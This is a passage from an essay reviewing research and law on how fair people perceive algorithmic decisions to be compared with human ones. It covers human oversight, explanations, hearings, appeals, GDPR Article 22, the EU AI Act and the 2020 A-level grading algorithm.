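| School admissions | 4.70 | 4.86 | 5.29 | 5.15 |
| Refugee placement | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.00 |

High human involvement had the best average fairness rating in every setting. In school admissions, its lead over a human alone could easily be due to chance. In policing, people rated it clearly fairer than a human alone, even though they rated the human alone and the machine alone almost identically. The human therefore can't have been restoring something that only the machine lacked. Participants may have wanted the officer and the algorithm to check each other.

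Ratings of expected accuracy support that interpretation. Across the three settings, participants gave high involvement an average of 5.20 for accuracy, more than they gave the human or the machine alone. In a mediation analysis, expected accuracy explained a considerable part of why they rated high involvement as fairer than a human alone. It did not explain the low fairness ratings of the machine alone, so participants seem to have expected two assessments to be more accurate than one and, separately, to have disliked having no human in the process.

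High involvement saves little work because the official still analyses every case. An agency that adopts an algorithm to reduce its workload is more likely to want something like low involvement.

### Who goes first, and who gets through

People also care whether the AI goes first or second. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Who should be first?* that a process seemed less just when the AI went after a human than when it went before one. People thought going second gave the AI more power than its abilities justified. The effect was weaker when they considered the AI capable.

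Ling, Shao and Cai's *Who Leads the Dance?* (2026) found the same preference for putting the AI first in three online experiments on investment, consumer recommendations and promotions. The advantage was larger when the outcome was unfavourable and when people thought the AI was less capable.

People may prefer the human to go second because they want someone to correct what the AI has missed. A manager who goes second can see the total of 74 and allow for the sick leave, whereas if the manager goes first, the AI may reduce a careful account of the employee's year to another score. People could equally prefer this order because they think a human should have the authority to make the final decision, whatever that human knows.

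However, a human's final decision does little for people the AI has already rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, an AI selects 100, and a recruiter reads those 100 applications carefully. The employer can truthfully say that a human makes the final choice, but the AI rejected the other 900 applicants. The recruiter never sees their applications, including any with a career gap that the recruiter would have understood.

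Automated recruitment filters are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. More than 90 per cent of those whose companies had a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank applicants. And 88 per cent agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their CVs don't exactly match the job description.

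Yet the US job seekers in the 2026 conjoint experiment valued a human who chose among applicants already screened by the AI almost as much as one who decided with the AI's suggestions. An employer can therefore probably gain most of the perceived fairness of a human decision even if no human considers most applicants.

### A supervisor who may never open the file

Supervision has the least consistent results. Wang, Harper and Zhu found little benefit from having staff consider an algorithm's decisions case by case. Yurrita and colleagues detected no effect of human oversight on the perceived fairness of loan decisions.

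One explanation is that a supervisor does not necessarily supply any context. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and its supervisor opens 200 files at random, someone with unusual circumstances has about a 2 per cent chance that a human will consider them. Picking the files that look doubtful doesn't solve the problem. In the bonus example, the rule has no column for sick leave, so a supervisor who saw a total of 74 would have no reason to look more closely.

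The school admissions results fit this explanation. A pupil's prospects depend heavily on personal circumstances, and low human involvement closed only about a third of the gap in perceived fairness between the machine and the human. People still rated this arrangement clearly less fair than a human deciding alone (p = 0.004). The judge who relied fully on an AI tool is another example of a human who was present but contributed nothing.

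Averaged over the three settings, low human involvement scored 4.84, significantly higher than the machine alone and not detectably lower than the human alone. People therefore saw some value in having an official who usually just follows the algorithm. This may be partly because they valued the possibility of a remedy, which the machine-only version ruled out. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people will accept a fair amount of delegation to a machine as long as a human keeps the power to intervene.

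The explanation also doesn't fit the result of Wang, Harper and Zhu well, since case-by-case consideration suggests that staff would look at the file. Their participants had already seen the algorithm's verdict, which may have mattered so much that a promise about staff made little difference. The hiring exercise that the University of Kansas describes can't show whether human review closes the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, because the researchers found no such gap.

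Researchers could test the explanation by telling one group that the supervisor checks 1 case in 50, another that the supervisor checks every case, and a third that the supervisor has read this person's file and written a note about it. Fairness ratings should rise steeply across the three groups if people want someone to consider their circumstances, but should be much the same if they only want somebody to be responsible.

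Employers' descriptions of human review are often too vague to place on such a scale. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites survey data in which 80 per cent of organizations using AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review. That could mean a recruiter reads each rejected application or spends a few seconds confirming a batch.

### Review after a rejection

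When a rejected applicant asks for a review, the reviewer knows which case to examine, and the applicant can point out what the AI missed. Reconsideration is therefore better suited than general supervision to supplying context, but it helps only applicants who know they can ask for it and are willing to do so.

In the job-seeker experiment, human re-review after a rejection had a little over half the effect of having a human make the original decision. This comparison is rough because the description gave no success rate for re-reviews. People may also reasonably prefer to have the decision made correctly the first time.

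The reviewer's identity may matter less than how the review is done. According to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2022 research by Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

### What the law requires

Legal rules on human involvement only loosely match what people find fair. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, which amounts to a right to reconsideration that includes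 voice.

A token signature does not count as human involvement. European data protection authorities advise that the person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, if an official almost always follows the algorithm without analysing the case, the decision probably still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though many people find that arrangement acceptable.

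In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender had refused that person credit after receiving the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, so an agency can't escape Article 22 just because someone at another company formally makes the final choice. The same reasoning could apply to an outside firm that scores job applicants for an employer.

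The GDPR also makes it harder to give an AI some kinds of context. Sick leave records are health data, and Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data only under stricter conditions, such as explicit consent. A company that fixes its bonus formula by adding sick leave may therefore have more reason to have a human make the final decision.

The EU's AI Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require them to look at every application.

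These duties do not apply to recruitment yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Zhao and Wei report that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act now generally permits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. After making such a decision, organizations must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

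New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers using the hiring and promotion tools it covers to obtain a recent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it does not require human review. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give more weight to their own assessment than to the AI's score can therefore fall outside the law, and its applicants then have no right under it to an audit or a notice.

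## What explanations, hearings and appeals add

A human reviewer can allow for three months of sick leave only if someone mentions it. In the bonus example, the company could explain the total of 74 to the employee, hold a hearing before it sets the bonus, or offer an appeal afterwards.

An explanation may show the employee that sales counted for 80 per cent and mentoring for 20, but the company learns nothing new from it. At a hearing or an appeal, the employee can give the company the missing fact. At a hearing, the employee doesn't yet know the result and has to guess what will matter. Someone who assumes that the company has already adjusted the sales figure may spend the time talking about mentoring. At an appeal, the employee knows the result and, with a good explanation, knows what to dispute, but has to persuade the company to change its decision.

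Experiments so far have found nearly the opposite of what we should expect if people rate algorithms as less fair because algorithms lack context. If that is the reason, a hearing should narrow the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and humans, and an explanation should do little unless it shows that the algorithm used the context.

### Reasons for a rejection

In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 Austrians to imagine applying for a senior marketing manager job. The application went rather badly, with interview questions that felt too personal, and ended in a rejection by email. Either a conversational AI or a human recruiter held the interview and chose who went through to the next round. Half of the emails gave no reason. The other half explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management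 and in the industry. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | AI, no reason | AI, reason given | Human, no reason | Human, reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process fairness | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Outcome fairness | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |

Giving the reason raised process fairness by 0.40 points for the AI and 0.20 for the recruiter. The difference between those gains could easily be due to chance (0.194 in the regression, p = 0.142). Its confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.45, so the reason may have closed all of the original 0.42-point gap or none of it. The AI gained clearly more than the recruiter in outcome fairness (by 0.264, p = 0.002) and interpersonal treatment (by 0.324, p = 0.009). Malin and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help human recruiters more. They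 list that prediction as supported for process fairness, but the estimated gain was larger for the AI.

People rated an AI that gave a reason about as fair as a recruiter who gave none. When both gave reasons, people still rated the recruiter's process 0.22 points fairer. Even a good reason improved ratings only slightly, and every average was well below the midpoint of 3.

The reason had nothing to do with the intrusive questions, but people who read it viewed the whole process and their treatment by the company more favorably. They may have seen the effort to explain as a sign of respect, or the reason may have improved their general impression of the company.

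The researchers excluded 390 people over 59, the age they give as the average for retirement in Austria. Among the remaining participants, older people rated the AI's process as less fair than younger people did, but age made no clear difference to ratings of the recruiter's process. The gap between ratings of the AI and the recruiter might therefore have been wider in the full sample.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared several kinds of reasons for official refusals. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an asylum seeker could not move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother could not have a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate could not join a master's course in psychology. Either an official had signed the letter, or it was unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

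The letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, the first gave no reason, and the second mentioned only "the applicable regulations". The third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent selects. The fourth gave this rule and added that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. The fifth gave the rule and the direct reason, which was that the centres she had chosen had no places left.

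The table shows how much each reason raised fairness ratings, compared with no reason, and how much lower the ratings for automated decisions still were than those for human ones. Each rating is the average of outcome and procedural fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reason in the letter | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.58 |
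| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Direct reason | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

The last two letters closed about two-thirds of the gap. They closed nearly all of it for university admissions, leaving 0.08 points or less, but left 0.26 to 0.36 points for daycare places. The general rule alone did not detectably narrow the gap.

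This is the best evidence that an explanation can make an automated decision seem nearly as fair as a human one. The successful letters applied the rule to the person's own case, which suggests that this kind of explanation works. That fits the idea that people want individualized consideration and doubt more often that they get it from a machine than from a human. But the automated letters lacked both a human author and a signature, so a specific reason may have partly made up for a letter that otherwise looked curt.

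An explanation can raise ratings even when it gives the reader no new information. Mentioning "applicable regulations" raised the ratings of human decisions by 0.39 points, although officials always have to follow them. In the university case, an official who wrote only this was rated about as highly as one who gave an individual reason.

Giving a reason for a particular decision seems to improve an algorithm's perceived fairness more than describing how the system works in general. In the interview experiment by Newman and colleagues, for example, reading the criteria made the human evaluators seem fairer, but not the algorithm.

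### Finding out what the rule left out

The daycare letters gave the mother no new grounds for complaint. If the centres are full, knowing more about her family would not create a place. An explanation can have a very different effect on someone whose circumstances should have mattered to the decision.

Suppose employees need a total of 80 to get a bonus. The company explains that the employee who was on sick leave got 56 points for sales and 18 for mentoring, and would have reached 80 with a sales score of 77.5 instead of 70. The explanation is accurate, specific and easy to understand. But the employee made those sales in nine months, and even on the cautious estimate, in which the leave fell in the slack season, their sales score for a full year would have been 77.8. The employee now knows that they missed the bonus because of the leave and that the rule never allowed for it. Without the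 explanation, they might have assumed somebody had taken the leave into account and their colleagues had done better.

For this employee, the suggestion about a higher sales score amounts to advice not to fall ill. In the daycare case, the hypothetical reason implied that the mother had been too choosy, which may similarly explain why people considered the direct reason fairer.

Average ratings can hide this effect. If an explanation raises perceived fairness by 0.4 points for nine employees in ten and lowers it by 1.5 points for the tenth, the average still rises by 0.21. Most experiments don't include anyone like the tenth employee, because their invented applicants have no unusual circumstances for an explanation to expose.

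The closest evidence comes from Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*. They trained a model on real home loan data and showed 397 people applications it had rejected. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second group also saw which factors an automated system had used, a third saw the order of their importance as well, and a fourth saw three changes that would each have got the loan approved.

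Participants rated informational fairness, here meaning whether they had enough information to judge the decision, from 1 to 5. The average rose across the four groups, from 2.71 to 2.93, 3.30 and 3.68. The list of factors on its own did not score significantly higher than no explanation. The share of people who wanted more information fell from 79 per cent in the first group to 22 per cent in the last.

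However, some people responded to the list with new questions. In the group that saw only the factors, 23 per cent wanted the company to justify its choice, and some asked why it had left out other factors, such as what the applicant wanted the money for. Of those who also saw the order of importance, 10 per cent asked why the system ignored certain facts about the applicant. Others objected to factors on the list. One participant thought it unfair that gender counted at all, and wanted to know how much it counted.

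People can also feel well informed without thinking the procedure is fair. Schoeffer and colleagues found that extra information raised trust in the system mainly by making people feel better informed. After accounting for that effect, they found that more information was associated with slightly less trust, possibly because people disliked some of what they learned. The researchers also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm was less fair once they understood it, because it was based on a different idea of fairness from their own.

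No experiment here directly tests whether an explanation makes a decision seem less fair by revealing that it left out a relevant circumstance. If it does, the explanation hasn't necessarily failed, even though the fairness rating is lower. The employee on sick leave has learned something true about the bonus rule and can now tell the company what to reconsider.

### A hearing in front of a machine

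Hearings give people a chance to supply context before the decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans value a hearing when the judge is an algorithm. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read about a man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

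Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was also either easy to understand, because it followed a flowchart anyone could check, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

In the second experiment, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the human's on a 7-point scale. A hearing raised the human's rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23. An understandable decision raised the human's rating by 0.34 points and the algorithm's by 0.26. So participants saw some value in a hearing even before a machine, contrary to what many critics of robot judges would have predicted.

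But the hearing did not narrow the gap. Based on the confidence interval, it helped the algorithm at most about 0.07 points more than it helped the human. Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving people who face an algorithm procedural benefits they would not get from a human. By their estimates, an algorithm that holds a hearing and gives an understandable decision seems about as fair as a human judge who does neither. This could matter where courts are too busy to hear everyone, but it doesn't help when an algorithm replaces a judge who already holds hearings.

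The result fits poorly with the theory that people mainly object to algorithms' lack of context. If participants thought the algorithm lacked facts about John, letting him supply them should have improved its perceived fairness more than the human's. But in both versions of the bail case, participants had already read that the decision maker had information about John's background and any extenuating circumstances, so a hearing had less to add. Participants may also have doubted that an algorithm could use what John told it, and some may have disliked the idea of a computer assessing his emotions.

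The researchers also asked people for four beliefs that might explain the gap. In a mediation analysis, these accounted for the following shares of it:

| Belief about the decision | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| The decision maker is usually correct | 29.3% |
| The decision maker considered all relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The decision maker understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments | 2.0% |

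These figures support the view that people fear decisions based on incomplete information. The belief about relevant facts, which is close to Newman and colleagues' idea, mattered far more than voice. The figures are weaker evidence against the relational view than they appear, because participants were not asked how respectfully the judge had treated John. The calculation also rests on strong assumptions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

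A follow-up by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), with 7,651 participants, found that the fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even when the review was minimal. A hearing had not closed the gap, although it could add context. It is hard to explain both results if missing context is the main reason people rate algorithms as less fair.

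### Appeals with and without new facts

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied explanations and appeals together. Their 267 participants read that a bank had turned down Kim's online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Some participants learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. In some versions, a bank employee checked any case in which the algorithm had low confidence.

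The study also compared two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the information Kim had already given. Only the first appeal lets Kim add context, although a new person might interpret the existing facts differently.

Explanations clearly raised informational fairness, and appeals clearly raised procedural fairness. A Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that the employee's checks had no effect on procedural fairness. In a regression, overall fairness was more closely related to procedural fairness (0.87) than to informational fairness (0.27). This suggests that a bank with a limited budget would do better to offer an appeal than a longer explanation.

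The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in procedural fairness (p = 0.45). Ratings of two of its components, on a scale from −3 to 3, were also similar:

| | Kim could express a view | Kim could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| New information, same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Same information, new person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

People did not feel that Kim had more of a voice when the appeal let Kim add facts than when it did not. This is only weak evidence against the context view, because the story gave Kim no specific fact to add, such as an illness or an old debt that somebody else had run up. The study also had about 90 people for each kind of appeal, so it would probably have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.4.

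With either kind of appeal, the average ratings stayed below zero, meaning that participants still disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. This may be because the appeal came only after the bank had decided without hearing from Kim. When asked what would make the process fairer, 47 of the 267 participants wanted some way for Kim to discuss the case with a person. Only 17 mentioned the need to consider individual circumstances, while 44 weighed the pros and cons of a standard process that treats everyone alike.

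Yurrita Semperena and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that an appeal raised perceived procedural fairness equally whether or not people also got an explanation. An explanation should make an appeal more useful by showing people what to challenge, but participants may have valued each as a good feature without working out how they combine. The US job seekers possibly did the same when they gave an appeal and an explanation similar weights. Another reason may be that even participants who got no explanation saw the list of information the bank had requested, so they already had something to dispute.

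Other research suggests that people want to take part in a review. In the 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, people thought the fairest kind of review was one done by a human in which they could participate. Some said participating gave the reviewer a chance to understand their situation fully, while others thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable result.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer human reviewers because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. People who wanted more control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly. This can be consistent with the view that people want their context considered, because explaining an illness is one way to influence a reviewer. But someone who hopes to influence a reviewer by pleading wants a more lenient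 decision rather than a better informed one.

Appeals don't always help. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues cite earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer.

A practical problem with appeals is what they allow people to challenge. In a preliminary study with 58 people, 28 wanted to challenge the factors behind a loan decision or how they were weighted, and 10 wanted to challenge the use of AI at all. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, raises the question of what grounds anyone has to contest a decision if the algorithm followed the process its makers programmed.

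In the bonus example, the employee's sales score really was 70 and the company added up the total correctly. A reviewer who is only allowed to check for errors in the data or arithmetic would have to confirm the total of 74, however sympathetically they listened. The employee needs a reviewer who can depart from the rule or change it. The company would then have to decide whether to apply the same correction to other employees who were on leave but didn't appeal.

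### Rights to an explanation and to a challenge

European law gives people some rights to explanations, hearings and appeals, but most of these rights depend on how much a human took part in the decision. When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

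On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled what people must be told about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

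A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The judgment links the explanation to the right to challenge the decision, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

The kind of explanation the court suggested resembles the one in the bonus example, where a sales score of 77.5 would have been enough. That explanation need not mention the sick leave, since the rule never used it. American credit law has a similar limit. Lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, or tell them they can ask for the reasons, but these must be factors the lender actually considered. In both systems, people usually have to notice for themselves that something is missing.

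Article 16 of the GDPR also lets people add context. They can have incomplete personal data completed, including by adding a statement of their own, where this is relevant to the organization's use of the data. The right applies even if a human makes the decision. An employee could use it to put the sick leave on file next to the sales score, but the article does not require the company to reconsider the bonus. For that, the employee would need the right under Article 22 to contest a decision.

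Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the decision based on an AI's output. People can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only AI systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a hearing or an appeal.

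Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the postponement of the duties on high-risk systems affects it. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it may formally apply already, but the rules that define high-risk systems appear to be postponed. A rejected job applicant may therefore struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and would do better to use the GDPR where it applies.

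In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may rely on a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal kept the right to contest such decisions. It would also have let organizations refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts interpret that, it could affect a rejected applicant who wants the data mainly to argue for a different result.

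## When a procedure seems fair but is not

Suppose two companies use the same bonus rule, and each gives a total of 74 to an employee who was on sick leave. At the first company, a manager listens to the employee for half an hour, explains the rule kindly and confirms the 74. The second company holds no meeting but changes its formula to allow for the leave, which raises the employee's total. Employees might well rate the first company as fairer because they can see the effort it made, even though only the second company fixed the mistake.

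No single test can show whether a procedure is actually fair, partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. But researchers can check some things without asking for anyone's opinion, such as whether the decisions used accurate facts, whether similar people got similar results, whether mistakes fell mostly on one group, and whether anyone corrected them.

### Why perceived fairness counts at all

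Employers, courts and public agencies need people to accept decisions that go against them, and people do so more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Newman and colleagues surveyed university staff, who expected to feel less attached to an employer that let an algorithm decide. In 2020, England's exam regulator had to abandon a grading algorithm within days of using it because the public would not accept the results.

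Cooperation is only worth having if the procedure is actually fair, though. Someone who trusts a faulty procedure has less reason to appeal, so the people running it hear about fewer of its faults.

Complaints also supply facts that a company may lack, such as the employee's sick leave. An average fairness rating is much less informative because it depends heavily on whether people got the outcome they wanted. In the experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu, failing to get the qualification lowered ratings far more than very unequal error rates did. If the two effects are additive, people who passed under the biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than people who failed under the less biased one.

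### Reviewers who make decisions worse

People generally like having a human involved, but the human doesn't necessarily improve the decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students, to predict how American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. For one group, the estimate they received became their answer, while the other group could change it first.

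The first group chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and being able to adjust the estimate raised that by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their answers but slightly less accurate. Their predictions missed the student's true percentile by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust the estimates. More worryingly, participants changed the estimates with the largest errors less often than the others (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent), and by smaller amounts.

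These participants were making predictions about other people, and choosing a model's advice isn't the same as judging it fair. They also saw the same nine facts as the model. The model's largest errors were for students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing in the profiles would have revealed this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reviewer with no extra context adds little, but a reviewer who knew a student had been ill might have done better.

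Reviewers can also pass on an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 Americans four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The participants were from an online research panel, not professional recruiters. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs.

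| AI recommendations | Participants who favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Both White candidates and neither of the others | 90% |
| Both of the others and neither White candidate | 9% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% |

The 90 per cent figure applies only to the most extreme bias. With moderate bias, which the researchers based on how real language models ranked CVs, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. In some conditions, participants followed the advice even when they thought it was poor, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

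The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie and didn't lower the quality of the choice. Each participant also saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, which made the pattern hard to notice. A recruiter who used the same system for months might notice it. Even so, an employer with such a system could truthfully tell applicants that a human makes every decision.

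Whether the human or the AI judges first may matter too. In two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support distorted their judgements, particularly when they received it before forming their own. Jiang and colleagues found that people consider a process more just when the AI goes first, so the order that seems fairer may also make a reviewer less independent.

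*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, while those who liked automation relied on it too much. Paying reviewers for good performance had no consistent effect. An employer that picks enthusiasts to supervise its AI may therefore miss more of its errors.

Laws have mostly assumed that human oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption these policies share. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green worries most that oversight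 gives agencies false confidence in poor algorithms and lets them shift the blame for errors to junior staff.

Human review can sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and Green cites an evaluation in which the staff overrode many of its errors. An agency has to find out whether its own reviewers are more like the staff in Allegheny or the police in London.

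### Explanations that can't show bias

A truthful explanation can make a biased system seem fair. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it refused her loan because of her short employment history. She may find this reasonable, but she can't see that the bank's rule turns down twice as many creditworthy women as men, because that only shows up across many applications. An explanation of one decision is poorly suited to revealing bias against a group, though it can reveal that the decision missed a fact about the person.

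Explanations don't reliably help the people who review decisions either. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate.

Explanations that specifically warn about bias may do better. Daish and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. When participants saw an AI's advice with a chart of its possible ethnic bias, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. However, the researchers had designed the advice to be balanced, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the same kind of advice alone. The charts also showed randomly generated levels of bias, so participants could not have used them to correct a real fault. The charts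 may simply have reminded people to be careful.

### The A-level grades of 2020

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades because universities rely on A levels, which students usually take at 18, to decide whom to admit. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and to rank the students within each grade.

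Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how a statistical model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. The model started from the school's results in earlier years and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in previous exams than their predecessors. The ranking then determined who got which grade. If the model gave a school two A grades in history and nothing higher, these went to the top two students in the ranking. The model put more weight on teachers' grades where there were too few students, past and present, for a reliable prediction.

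Ofqual had a serious fairness argument for adjusting teachers' grades. Unadjusted, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, and some schools were more optimistic than others. Without an adjustment, a student with a cautious teacher would have lost out.

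But the model made a student's grade depend on how others at the same school had done. If no one at a school had ever received an A*, an outstanding student there could rank first and still have little chance of one, unless the whole year group had strong earlier results. The ranking recorded that this student came first, but not by how much. Protesters chanted "Fuck the algorithm", which Green cites as an example of public resistance to inflexible automated decisions.

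Students also had little voice. Ofqual told schools not to discuss the teachers' grades with students before results day, to protect teachers from pressure. Schools could appeal if they thought the data or the allocation of grades contained an error, and students could take an exam in the autumn. Neither option let a student argue that the school's past results were a poor guide to their own ability.

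The algorithm's grades matched the teachers' for 59 per cent of A-level entries and were within one grade for 96.4 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021). But a student can lose a university place over one grade. And 10 per cent of students received calculated grades that were at least three grades lower than their teachers', presumably in total across all their subjects.

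After the protests, Ofqual told exam boards to give every student the higher of the two grades, which raised at least one A-level grade for more than two-thirds of students. It is much less clear that this change made the grades fairer. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) compared the grade gaps between groups of students with the gaps in 2018 and 2019. It found no evidence that either the algorithm's grades or the final grades were systematically biased against students from poorer families or with protected characteristics such as ethnicity. The algorithm's grades stayed slightly closer to the earlier pattern than the final grades did. These results are reassuring about new bias, but they are little evidence of whether the earlier gaps were fair or whether individual students got the right grade.

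Nobody can check that last point, because no exam results exist to compare with the teachers' grades. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than grades in previous years. The rise was slightly larger at private schools, but apart from students' earlier results, all the student and school characteristics studied explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A-level grades.

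Students' earlier results predicted the grades teachers gave them slightly better than they predicted grades in normal years. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers' grades may not have reflected the luck involved in exams, or that teachers may have relied too heavily on past results and considered individual differences too little. If the second explanation is right, the grades took less account of individuals than people probably assumed.

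Giving everyone the higher grade was easy to accept because nobody's grade fell. But students compete for university places, so a student with a cautious teacher could still lose a place to one with an optimistic teacher. The protesters had identified a real flaw in the algorithm, but the public's preference for the replacement isn't evidence that it was fairer overall.

### Are people owed individual treatment?

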